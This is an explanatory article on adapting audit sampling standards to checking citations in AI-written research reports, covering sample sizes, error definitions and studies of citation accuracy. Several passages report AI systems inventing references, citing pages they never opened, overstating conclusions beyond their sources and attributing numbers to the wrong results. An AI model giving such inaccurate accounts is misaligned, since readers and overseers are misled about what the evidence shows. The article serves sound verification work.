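# Audit sampling for checking citations and claims in AI outputs

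## What is audit sampling, and why apply it to AI outputs?

Audit sampling means checking some of the entries in a set of accounts to reach a conclusion about all of them. Financial auditors have worked this way since the early twentieth century because large companies record too many transactions to trace each one back to an invoice. Readers of AI-written reports now face a similar problem. An AI system can search the web and return a long report in which most statements carry a citation. The reader can check any one citation but seldom has time to check them all.

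AI research reports can be long and contain many citations. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research systems on 144 cases, reports averaged about 5,270 words from Claude Opus 5 and about 8,990 from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. Even for shorter reports of 1,500 to 4,000 words, *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) gives a median of more than 70 in-text citations. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) counted 113 web addresses per query for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research and 41 for OpenAI's equivalent, both 2025-generation systems.

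Suppose a report has 300 cited claims, and it takes ten minutes to open a source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Checking everything would take 50 hours. A reader with five hours can check 30 claims, and must use the results to decide how far to trust the other 270. Most people check far fewer. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), the rate at which participants hovered over or clicked on references stayed below 25% on every platform, but their satisfaction with the answers remained high.

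### What an auditor does instead

Before about 1900, many audits covered every transaction of the year. American companies then grew too large for this, according to the *Proposed Audit Guide* (1982), a draft manual from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and auditors began to test selected items. For decades they did so with little theory. A programme of audit procedures printed in the Federal Reserve Bulletin in 1917 suggested selecting "a few book items" of inventory. In 1955 the profession published the testing plans that several accountants had drawn up for the same case, and found no clear pattern in how much testing they thought necessary. Auditors began using statistical methods in the 1950s, though some had doubts, and a committee of the institute accepted the methods in 1962. A reader who checks a few citations in an AI output today is doing roughly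 what auditors did in 1917, testing a few items with little theory to guide the selection.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of American public companies. Its current sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to fewer than all of the items in an account, or in a group of similar transactions, "for the purpose of evaluating some characteristic" of the whole. Whether a test counts as sampling therefore depends on its purpose. The AICPA gives the example of an auditor who tests the valuation of several large inventory items. The auditor is not sampling if the aim is only to find mistakes in those items. But if the auditor uses the same tests to judge the entire inventory, they are a sample, and the auditor has to ask whether they can support that conclusion. Likewise, it is sensible for a reader to look up three claims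 in an AI output because they seem odd, but the reader learns only about those three claims.

The PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty in an audit by weighing the cost and time of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong decision based on a sample might do. When that comparison does not favour sampling, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data." The board adds that this is seldom the case in auditing, but it may be more common with AI outputs. A doctor who means to act on five statements about a drug should check all five, however long the report around them. For someone using the same report as background reading, a sample may be enough, so two readers of one text can reasonably check different amounts.

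### How a sample can mislead

The PCAOB divides the uncertainty of an audit into two parts. The first, sampling risk, is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion because the auditor checked only some items. A sample may have a higher or lower error rate than the whole. If 30 of the 300 claims in the example are wrong, random samples of 30 will contain three wrong claims on average, but about 4 in every 100 samples will contain none. A larger sample reduces this risk.

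Nonsampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion that would remain even if the auditor checked every item. It can come from choosing the wrong procedure or from overlooking an error in a document the auditor did examine. For example, an auditor who asks customers to confirm the debts in the books will not discover a debt that nobody entered. Checking AI outputs carries both kinds of risk. A reader who confirms only that a cited paper exists will not notice that the paper reached a different conclusion, and a tired reader may open the right page and miss that the trial was in mice.

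The AICPA points out that no sampling method measures nonsampling risk. The PCAOB holds that planning, supervision and the proper conduct of a firm's practice can make this risk negligible. (An amended version of the PCAOB paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) That is a lot to assume even of an accounting firm. Someone working alone to check citations has no supervisor or second reviewer, and a larger sample doesn't make up for their absence.

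Sampling risk can lead to two wrong conclusions. Incorrect acceptance means concluding that an account is sound when it contains a material error, one large enough to change a reasonable user's decision. Incorrect rejection means concluding that a sound account is materially wrong. The PCAOB treats incorrect rejection as a matter of efficiency, because an auditor who suspects a problem does more work and would ordinarily reach the right answer. After an incorrect acceptance, the auditor has no reason to look again, so the error stays in the accounts.

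For a reader of AI text, incorrect acceptance means relying on a report whose errors exceed what the reader would tolerate. Here too, it is generally more serious than incorrect rejection, which only adds work if the reader then checks further. But if the reader discards a sound report and decides without it, they lose the benefit of the report, and no later check will recover it.

### Drawing the sample

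Auditors may use statistical or nonstatistical sampling, and the PCAOB accepts that either can provide sufficient evidence when the auditor applies it properly. Both require judgment, but only statistical sampling uses probability theory to quantify sampling risk. Random selection makes this calculation possible, but the AICPA considers even a rigorously random sample nonstatistical if the auditor does not evaluate the results statistically.

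In haphazard selection, the auditor picks items without any special reason, for instance by pulling vouchers (the papers that document payments) out of a drawer. For tests of account balances, the PCAOB allows this as one way to obtain a representative sample. The AICPA warns that the auditor may favour unusual vouchers or skip the first and last in the drawer. It also excludes haphazard selection from statistical sampling because, unlike with random selection, nobody can calculate the probability of drawing a particular combination of items.

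Scrolling through an AI report and clicking here and there is haphazard selection. The clicks probably favour the opening paragraphs, familiar journals and pages without a paywall, which may have different error rates from the rest. In auditing, random sampling took extra work because staff had to be trained and items had to be drawn from records in no particular order. With a numbered list of claims, it takes almost no effort, since any spreadsheet can pick 30 numbers between 1 and 300. Sampling informally doesn't reduce the number of checks, either. The PCAOB expects a proper nonstatistical sample to be ordinarily at least as large as an efficient statistical one.

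Taking every tenth item from a random starting point is usually acceptable too, but a repeating pattern in the list can skew the sample. The AICPA describes a construction payroll that lists workers in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. Taking every tenth name selects either only crew leaders or none. Similarly, if every tenth claim in an AI report were a summary conclusion, the sample would contain either only summary conclusions or none.

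### From the ledger to the AI text

The parts of an audit have counterparts in an AI-written report. The pairings below are an interpretation and don't come from the auditing standards or the research on AI.

| Financial audit | AI-written report |
|---|---|
| Transaction | Item: one claim together with the source cited for it |
| Ledger | Sampling frame: the complete list of items |
| Voucher | Cited passage |
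| Materiality | Effect of an error on the reader's decision |
| Audit hours | Checking budget: the time available for checks |

The AICPA distinguishes auditors from pollsters and market researchers, who sample to estimate something unknown. An auditor starts with figures that someone else has compiled and tests whether they are substantially correct. A reader who checks a finished AI report against its list of sources is also testing existing claims, so in this respect audit sampling fits the task well.

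The first difficulty in sampling an AI report is getting a list of items to sample. A company gives its auditor a list of transactions, but a report is prose, so someone has to break it into items first. The conclusion won't cover anything that person leaves off the list. The AICPA notes that if someone has removed vouchers from a filing cabinet, a sample from the cabinet supports a conclusion only about the vouchers still in it. Even a perfect list contains only what the report includes. Just as an auditor samples shipping documents instead of bills to find sales that a company never billed, a reader has to search outside the report to find an important study that the AI system left out.

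A financial auditor can add a $100 error to a $10,000 error and compare the total with a limit, called the tolerable misstatement. Errors in an AI output, such as a wrong date and a wrong dosage, have no common unit, so they can't be added up in this way. The reader can weight each claim by how much depends on it, but the weights are judgments, and another reader might choose different ones.

The lack of internal controls may matter most. Companies have approvals, reconciliations and a division of duties, and an auditor who finds that these work can accept a weaker sample. An appendix to the PCAOB standard illustrates the relationship with a simple product:

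AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is the overall risk the auditor will accept of missing a material error. IR, inherent risk, is how prone the account is to such errors before any controls. CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop one, and AP is the risk that the auditor's other procedures miss it. TD is the risk of incorrect acceptance that the auditor can allow in the sample. For example, an auditor might accept an overall risk of 5% and set inherent risk at its maximum of 1. If controls would miss half of the material errors and other procedures would miss 30% of those that got past the controls, then TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, and a small sample is enough. With no controls or other procedures, CR and AP are both 1, so TD drops to 5% and the auditor needs a larger sample.

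The board offers this as an aid to planning and assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. Still, it shows the position of someone reading an AI report, who is usually in the second case. Some partial controls exist. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing their own links, the share of links that failed to resolve fell below 1%. Such a check helps control dead links but doesn't show whether a live page supports the claim, and a reader often cannot tell whether the system ran it.

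### AI answers with something to check

The voucher has the closest counterpart in the table, because AI developers set out to provide one. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model that answered questions with a quotation from a page it had found through Google Search. The software constrained the model's output so that each quotation matched the source exactly. A person could then judge the answer against a few lines of text instead of the whole page. Two systems from the same period provided part of this. WebGPT also referred to web sources, and LaMDA supplied only a web address.

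Human raters judged whether each GopherCite answer was plausible and supported by its quotation. Answers met both conditions 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% on questions that called for explanation. Menick and colleagues also found that the model could pick misleading evidence even from authoritative sources, so a supported answer might still be false. Auditors face a similar problem, since an invoice can match the ledger exactly and still be fraudulent.

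Reports have since become much longer, and models often cite documents they haven't opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) traced what two models did while writing 65 reports each. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of the 1,458 documents it cited, and OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of 496. Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets. Across seven systems, an AI judge rated at least 22% of the main conclusions in every test set as materially stronger than the cited evidence. A citation in such a report is some evidence that a relevant page exists, but much weaker evidence that a person or model has compared the page with the claim.

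Very little research applies audit methods to this problem. In the closest work, *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) study how far to trust a text after a check of some of its claims finds no errors. They show that adding true claims to a text with a fixed number of false ones makes the text more likely to pass and the pass less informative. They start from acceptance sampling, which is used to inspect batches of goods, and do not cite the auditing standards. They assume the checker never makes mistakes, and they tested their model on sets of claims from fact-checking datasets, so its performance on real AI reports is unknown.

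Other studies come close to audit sampling of cited claims. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated human audits of AI answers to benchmark questions. With 200 checked answers, its estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was typically within about 2.5 percentage points of the true 80.5%. But those were multiple-choice answers with a known key, which are far easier to check than cited claims. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 360 full reports from nine systems, but its AI judge requested source checks only for claims that could affect its verdict. That is a good way to use limited checking capacity, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the error rate among the unchecked claims.

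*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines sampling and materiality thresholds in the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of online platforms, but those audits assess a platform's conduct, not a text. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that no current benchmark follows the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. Much of the work of applying auditing to AI citations therefore has to start from the auditing methods themselves. The derivations and worked examples below that do this are new, and no standard-setter has endorsed them.

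## What counts as an item, and what counts as an error?

Before drawing a sample, a checker has to decide what counts as an item and what counts as an error. A result such as "at most 10% of the items are wrong" means little without these definitions, because two sensible definitions can give very different error rates for the same text.

Financial auditors also have to decide what counts as an error. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on sampling, the auditor should define an error so that "all, and only" the conditions relevant to the test count. Suppose an auditor writes to customers to confirm what they owe. One customer sent a payment before the confirmation date, but the company received it shortly afterwards. The customer's figure differs from the company's books, but this isn't a misstatement.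 If a clerk entered a payment under the wrong customer, that may not count either, because the total owed is still right. It could still be very important when the auditor assesses the risk of fraud.

In an AI report, too, what counts as an error depends on what the reader needs. A misspelt author name probably doesn't matter to someone reading about a drug for a sick relative, but it does to a librarian compiling a bibliography. Readers should decide whether such mistakes count as errors before they draw the sample, because once they have found one, it is tempting to pick whichever rule gives the result they hoped for.

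### One paragraph, counted five ways

Here is an invented paragraph from an AI report, with three sentences and two citations:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults, and the drug lowered their blood pressure by an average of 12 points (source A). It also cut strokes by a third and caused no serious side effects (source B). Most European guidelines now recommend it as a first treatment.

Suppose a checker opens both sources. Source A supports everything the paragraph attributes to it. Source B contains the stroke result but also describes nine patients who went to hospital with kidney problems. The paragraph's last sentence has no citation.

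| Item | Number in the paragraph | Wrong, if the uncited claim is not an error | Wrong, if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |
| Citation | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| Sentence | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 (67%) |
| Single factual claim | 5 | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Claim with its source | 4 | 1 (25%) | Not on this list |

A checker who only confirmed that the two sources exist would report an error rate of zero.

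Counting whole documents may suit a publisher who wants to know how many of thousands of manuscripts contain any error, but it won't help someone with a single report. Citations are the easiest to list, because the report usually ends with a list of them. But one citation can support a dozen claims, and the checker has to test all of them before passing the citation. Software can split a text into sentences, but a sentence may be half right, like the second one above. Counting single claims avoids this problem, but some claims have no source, and checking those requires new research.

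For checking citations, the best item is usually a claim paired with its source, because the checker then only has to decide whether the source supports the claim. This leaves out uncited claims, so the checker should count those separately. That doesn't require sampling, because the checker can find them by reading the report without opening any sources.

The reader also needs a rule for splitting sentences. "The trial enrolled 240 adults" could be one claim or four: that there was a trial, that it tested this drug, that the participants were adults and that there were 240 of them. Splitting it into four raises the number of items from four to seven and cuts the error rate from 25% to 14% without correcting any errors. Bańka and Chudziak found that extra true claims help a text pass, and splitting true claims more finely has the same effect because it adds items that will pass. One workable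 rule is to split a sentence only where one part could be wrong while the rest is right, and where that error would matter to the reader.

Claims with several citations also need a rule. The reader can count such a claim as one item and pass it if the sources together support it. Counting each claim-source pair as a separate item is stricter and reveals cited sources that add no support.

Researchers who study citations in medical journals use "quotation error" for a claim that misrepresents its source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, found that most of them had mixed units by dividing the number of wrong quotations by the number of references. Authors often cite a reference more than once, and the four studies that counted both had 1.66 quotations per reference. Mogull used quotations as the unit, defined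 errors more consistently, and estimated an error rate of 14.5%, compared with 20% to 25% in earlier reviews.

The highest of those earlier figures, 25.4%, comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) recalculated it as 17.0% from the same 28 studies, estimating the number of quotations where a study had counted only references.

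The gap can be much wider. In the Peer Review Congress abstract *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used an AI model to assess 2,898 citations to 100 heavily cited articles. The model marked 34% of the citations as wrong. By its judgments, 37% of the 2,000 citing articles contained an error, and 98% of the cited articles had been cited wrongly at least once. The model was only 69% accurate in testing, so none of these rates is reliable in itself, but all three come from the same judgments.

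### Which check finds which error

An existence check confirms that a cited source is real and correctly identified. It takes a minute or so, and software can do much of it. A support check confirms that the source says what the claim attributes to it, which requires finding and understanding the relevant passage.

| Error | Example | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A paper that nobody wrote | Existence check |
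| Real source wrongly identified | The right title with another paper's link | Existence check, if it compares the details |
| Source that does not support the claim | A paper on treating a cancer, cited for its cause | Support check |
| Misattributed number | A standard deviation given as an average | Support check |
| Overstated finding | "Cancer" where the authors studied only breast cancer | Support check |
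| Claim with no citation | A statement about guidelines with no source | Reading the report |

Invented sources can look convincing. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique in which 60% of the 30 references that researchers checked were made up. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow subject and carried the names of real urologists.

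A working link does not show that a cited paper exists. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for literature reviews on mental health. It invented 35 of its 176 citations. It gave a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of the invented ones, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated papers. The checker therefore has to compare the title and authors on the linked page with those in the report. A retraction notice is also worth looking for. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (Janse van Rensburg, 2025) lists retracted articles among citation problems, and a retracted article would pass a check for existence alone.

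Misattributed numbers are hard to catch because the number does appear in the source. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own result files. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the figure belonged to the baseline it was trying to beat. Another reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching entry in its files was the time a step had taken, 1.57 seconds. A check that only searched the files for each number would have accepted both. On the researchers' labelled samples, this kind of check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Someone checking a citation makes the same mistake if they search a PDF for "12%", find it and don't check what it refers to.

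Researchers often class overstatement as a minor error. In one of Mogull's examples, a study that had looked only at breast cancer was cited for the claim that a form of vitamin A in the blood had no association with cancer. That may be minor in a historical introduction, but it's serious for someone trying to find out whether the vitamin affects their risk of lung cancer. How to weigh an error's importance is a separate question from whether the claim is wrong.

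The definition of an error can change the error rate as much as the choice of item. In *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024) had students label 3,063 citations to 100 well-known articles, and found errors in 39%. More than a third of the errors were breaches of "etiquette", where it was unclear what the author was citing the article for, often because the citation was one of several in a bracket. Others were indirect citations, where the cited article had itself taken the information from elsewhere. The rate falls to 23% without these two types, and to 18% if only major errors count (the source contradicts the claim, fails to substantiate it or has nothing to do with it). All 100 articles were real, so a check that counted only invented sources as errors would have found none.

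The reader also has to decide how to treat items they can't check, such as a claim whose source is behind a paywall. Replacing these with other items would slant the sample towards sources that are free to read. IAASA permits a replacement only when the test doesn't apply to the item, as when the auditor draws a cheque that the company had properly cancelled. The equivalent in an AI report would be a sentence that makes no factual claim. If the test does apply but the auditor can't carry out either it or a suitable alternative, for instance because the documents have been lost, the item counts as an error.

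For tests of account balances, the PCAOB lets auditors stop pursuing missing items if counting them all as wrong wouldn't change the conclusion. Suppose a reader draws 30 claims, passes 27 and can't open the sources for the other three. If three errors in 30 would still be acceptable, the reader can stop there. Otherwise they need to find copies of the sources.

Counting an item that could not be checked as an error is a precaution, not evidence that the claim is false. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined numbers that their own software could not verify, most were traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in another. The reader should therefore record "could not check" separately from "checked and wrong", even if both go into the same total.

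### How common the errors are

In the largest study of invented references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. They searched for each reference's title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some titles fail to match because of misprints or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before language models became widespread as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.21% on bioRxiv, which both host papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The researchers estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

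These rates describe papers that people submitted, many of them written with little or no help from AI. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of experiments from 2023 to 2025, models asked directly for references invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of them. Many of these older models could not search the web. Neither set of figures gives the rate for current AI reports that cite pages found through a search.

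A second audit, led from Columbia University, found a far lower rate in much the same literature. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in The Lancet, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 125.6 million references from PubMed Central and checked the 97.1 million that had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. They found 4,046 invented references, or about 1 in 24,000. The rate rose steeply over the period, so late 2025 is a fairer comparison with Zhao and colleagues. The letter reports 51.3 per 10,000 papers for that quarter. If this counts references, and papers had about 39 checked references each (the overall average), then roughly 0.013% of references were invented, still some 20 times lower than 0.27%.

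The rule for listing references probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the Columbia list only if it carried another paper's identifier. Topaz and colleagues left out 23% of references. These were mostly to websites, books and reports, but they would also include any invented references without an identifier. The team also used several filters to avoid false accusations. Reviewers confirmed 91% of a sample of the references the system flagged, but nobody estimated how many invented references it missed.

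The same findings look more alarming as a share of papers. Topaz and colleagues found at least one invented reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023, and in 1 of every 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. According to CIDRAP, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Zhao and colleagues also found invented references spread across many papers, with only a few in each. Someone who samples references from a single paper can therefore easily miss one bad reference among 50.

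Both audits cover only invented sources. Zhao and colleagues think real citations that don't support the claims they are attached to are more common and harder to detect. Baethge and Jergas estimate a quotation error rate of 16.9% in human-written medical papers, based on 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations. About half of the errors were major. The studies varied so much that a new one could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

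Alfaqeeh and colleagues recently studied papers that nine AI agents had written on 15 open research problems, and labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 45 were settings or other figures that were not results. The labellers traced 158 of the other 211 to the right result and 47 to the wrong one, and could not find the remaining six anywhere. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, were real numbers in the wrong place. After the sample was weighted to represent all the numbers in the papers, the share was 81%.

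The 81% is a share of the unsupported numbers only, not of all the numbers checked. Even 53 out of 211 is not an error rate, because the researchers deliberately drew extra numbers that their software had already verified. They also left out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years. The study therefore could not have counted a claim of ten runs when the agent had done nine, or of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, although the benchmark's own AI judge had failed papers for these errors.

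| Study | What counts as wrong | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Title that matches no publication, above the earlier baseline | References | 0.21% to 1.91%, August 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Title missing from every database searched | References with a PubMed identifier | About 0.004%, 2023 to early 2026 |
| Topaz and colleagues | At least one such title | Papers | 0.36%, early 2026 |
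| Baethge and Jergas | Claim that misrepresents its source | Quotations in medical papers | 16.9% |
| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Number taken from the wrong result | Unsupported numbers | 81% |

No two rows have both the same error and the same denominator, so ranking them would be meaningless. A reader who wants to know the error rate of a particular AI report will have to measure it.

### Do trained people agree on what is wrong?

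A support check depends on judgment, and two careful people may judge the same citation differently. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept using the labels in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

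For example, suppose two people check 100 citations and each marks 80 as accurate and 20 as wrong. By chance they would both say "accurate" for 64% of the citations (0.8 × 0.8) and both say "wrong" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so p_e is 0.68. If they agree on 78 citations, kappa is (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.31. Most of that agreement is on citations they both marked as accurate. Of the 20 that each person marked as wrong, only nine are the same.

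Kappa was also 0.31 for the five life sciences students who labelled the 3,063 biomedical citations, up from 0.18 in an earlier round. The Peer Review Congress abstract repeats the 0.31 figure. The students agreed almost perfectly (0.96) on which sentences in the citing paper referred to the source, but they agreed much less on whether those sentences were accurate. Sarol and colleagues gave them eight labels, some of which overlap. For instance, a claim that oversimplifies a finding is hard to separate from one that the source fails to substantiate. The students also had to find the relevant passages in long articles, and often picked different ones.

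Other studies report much better agreement. Baethge and Jergas found an average kappa of 0.73 (range 0.61 to 0.96) in the seven studies that reported one. In their experience, checking a quotation is often straightforward. For the numbers in AI-written papers, two labellers reached a kappa of 0.89 with four labels and 0.96 when they judged only whether a number was traceable. These two figures are somewhat inflated because one labeller had revised four answers after a review found that they broke the written rules. Before that, kappa was 0.75 and 0.83, respectively. When the same person relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the first answers, only 75% of the labels matched.

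The low figure of 0.31 is therefore probably due more to the eight overlapping labels than to citation checking in general. Someone checking an AI report will do better with two labels, supported or not supported, and a few written examples of borderline cases. Baethge and Jergas also note that people may agree more about major errors than minor ones, so major errors are worth counting separately. A person working alone can check their own consistency by rechecking a few items a day later without looking at the first answers.

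### What the report left out

Sampling a report's citations can't reveal a study that the AI system left out, however large the sample. Auditors look for omissions by sampling from records outside the account they are testing. For example, to find a company's unrecorded debts, the PCAOB suggests that auditors sample payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it should already have recorded each one as a debt.

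A reader can run the same reverse test on an AI report, though the auditing standards don't cover this use. The reader starts with a list of relevant sources compiled independently of the report, such as the trials in a recent systematic review, then draws a random sample from the list and looks for each source in the report. No report can cite everything, so a missing source counts as an error only if it would have changed a conclusion. The reader opens each missing source to judge this.

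Suppose an AI report concludes that a drug prevents migraines, citing 12 trials, and every citation passes a support check. A systematic review lists 40 trials of the drug. A reader draws ten of these and finds four in the report. Of the six missing trials, five found no benefit. The citations are accurate, but the conclusion rests on a selection of favourable results. The error rate is 0% for the citations and 50% for the reverse test, in which five of the ten trials drawn were unfavourable and omitted. Averaging the two rates would make no sense because their denominators come from different lists.

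The test is only as good as the independent list. If the reader asks the same AI system to compile it, or repeats the system's own search, the list may lack the same studies as the report. A systematic review from 2024 won't include a trial from 2026, and may also miss unpublished trials. A register of clinical trials can help with those, because researchers are supposed to register a trial before they know its results.

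Many subjects have no such list. The reader can still search for evidence against the report's main conclusion, and one strong study may be enough to overturn it. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many contrary studies exist.

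## How many items must be checked, and what does a clean sample show?

In attribute sampling, the reader marks each checked item as right or wrong, then calculates how high the error rate of the whole text could be. The result depends on how many items the reader checks and how many errors they find. The length of the text makes little difference unless the reader wants to be sure of catching one or two isolated errors.

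### A sample with no errors

If a share p of the items is wrong, an item drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p. The chance that b random checks all come out clean is:

P(clean sample) = (1 − p)^b

When 10% of the items are wrong, one check comes out clean 90% of the time, five checks all come out clean 59% of the time, and 22 checks all come out clean 9.8% of the time. So a reader who accepts a text only after 22 clean checks will accept fewer than 1 in 10 of the texts in which 10% or more of the items are wrong.

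To plan a sample, the reader chooses a tolerable error rate and a risk of incorrect acceptance, then solves for b:

b ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − tolerable error rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Auditors usually quote the confidence level, which is 100% minus the risk. The formula gives these sample sizes:

| Tolerable error rate | Clean checks needed, 90% confidence | Clean checks needed, 95% confidence |
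|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Raising the confidence level from 90% to 95% adds about 30% to the number of checks, but cutting the tolerable error rate to a tenth of its value multiplies the number by ten. At ten minutes a check, 22 checks take under four hours, 59 take nearly ten hours and 299 take about 50 hours.

Most readers therefore can't check enough items to show that an error rate is very low. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) considers when a company can let software read financial documents without human review. To show that there is fewer than one error per 1,000 critical fields, the company needs about 2,995 clean checks. Showing that the rate of invented references is below 0.4%, roughly the level Zhao and colleagues found on arXiv, takes 748 clean checks, more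 than most reports have references. It makes more sense to have software check that every reference exists and to keep sampling for support checks.

The same formula can be solved for the error rate instead of the sample size. The upper limit after b clean checks is:

Upper limit = 1 − risk^(1/b)

When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence is close to 3 divided by the number of checks. For the reader with five hours and 30 clean checks, the exact limit is 9.5%, so a report of 300 claims could still contain more than 25 wrong ones.

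### When the checker finds errors

If an AI report had the 16.9% error rate that Baethge and Jergas estimated for medical papers, 30 checks would find about five errors on average, and fewer than 1 in 200 such samples would have no errors.

The upper limit after finding errors is the highest error rate at which a sample with so few errors would still occur with a probability equal to the risk. For one error, that means finding the p that solves:

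(1 − p)^b + b × p × (1 − p)^(b−1) = risk

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. Each further error adds another term, so auditors look up the answer in a table or use software. These upper limits, at 95% confidence, come from the AICPA's tables as reprinted by McGraw Hill:

| Items checked | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
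| 30 | 9.6% | 14.9% | 19.6% | 23.9% | 31.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% | 7.6% | 10.3% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 5.2% |

(The figure for 30 clean checks is 9.6% because the table rounds up.)

Comparing the sample's own error rate with the tolerable rate ignores sampling risk. Three errors in 30 checks is a rate of 10%, but up to 23.9% of the text could be wrong. The AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), the guide that followed its 1982 draft, gives a similar example with a tolerable rate of 5%. The auditor can accept a sample of 60 with no errors but not one with two errors, although two in 60 is only 3.3%.

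Even checking 100 claims leaves a wide range of possible error rates. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) presents a system that splits AI answers into claims and compares each with European heart guidelines. A doctor reviewed 100 claims that the system had accepted, without seeing its verdicts. From this the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%, or about 1 in 140 to 1 in 15. That difference could matter to a doctor choosing a treatment.

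A plan that accepts only clean samples also rejects many good texts. If 1% of a report's claims are wrong and the reader would tolerate 5%, the report should pass, but 59 random checks will find at least one error 45% of the time. The reader can lower this risk of incorrect rejection by deciding in advance to allow one error, which means checking more items. At 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the sample sizes in the AICPA tables are 59 if no errors are allowed, 93 if one is allowed and 124 if two are. With 93 checks and one error allowed, the same report fails 24% of the time.

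The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, publishes a similar set of plans in its *Financial Audit Manual* (2026). At 90% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the manual requires 45 checks if no errors are allowed, 78 if one is allowed, 105 for two, 132 for three and 158 for four. Each additional allowed error adds roughly 30 checks. The auditor has to choose a plan before starting, because adding checks after finding an error changes the risk.

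A failed test can still support a weaker conclusion. An auditor who finds one error in 45 checks cannot conclude that the rate is below 5%, but GAO's second table, for a tolerable rate of 10%, allows one error in 45. An auditor who first rated the risk of control failure as low may then raise the rating to moderate. Similarly, someone who wanted to base a decision on an AI report might instead use it only as background reading.

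### How many items do auditors check?

There is no official confidence level or tolerable rate, so accounting firms set their own. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), Christensen, Elder and Glover asked sampling experts at six large firms, including the Big Four, about their firms' policies. The figures below are for tests of controls, such as whether a manager approved each payment. These tests are the closest to citation checking because each item either passes or fails. The last column applies the formula above to the firms' answers.

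| Firm | Confidence | Tolerable error rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–90% | 10% | 9–22 |
| 2 | 90% | 10% | 22 |
| 3 | 90% | 6–9.5% | 24–38 |
| 4 | 90–95% | 5–10% | 22–59 |
| 5 | No figures given | No figures given | – |
| 6 | 90–95% | 6–10% | 22–49 |

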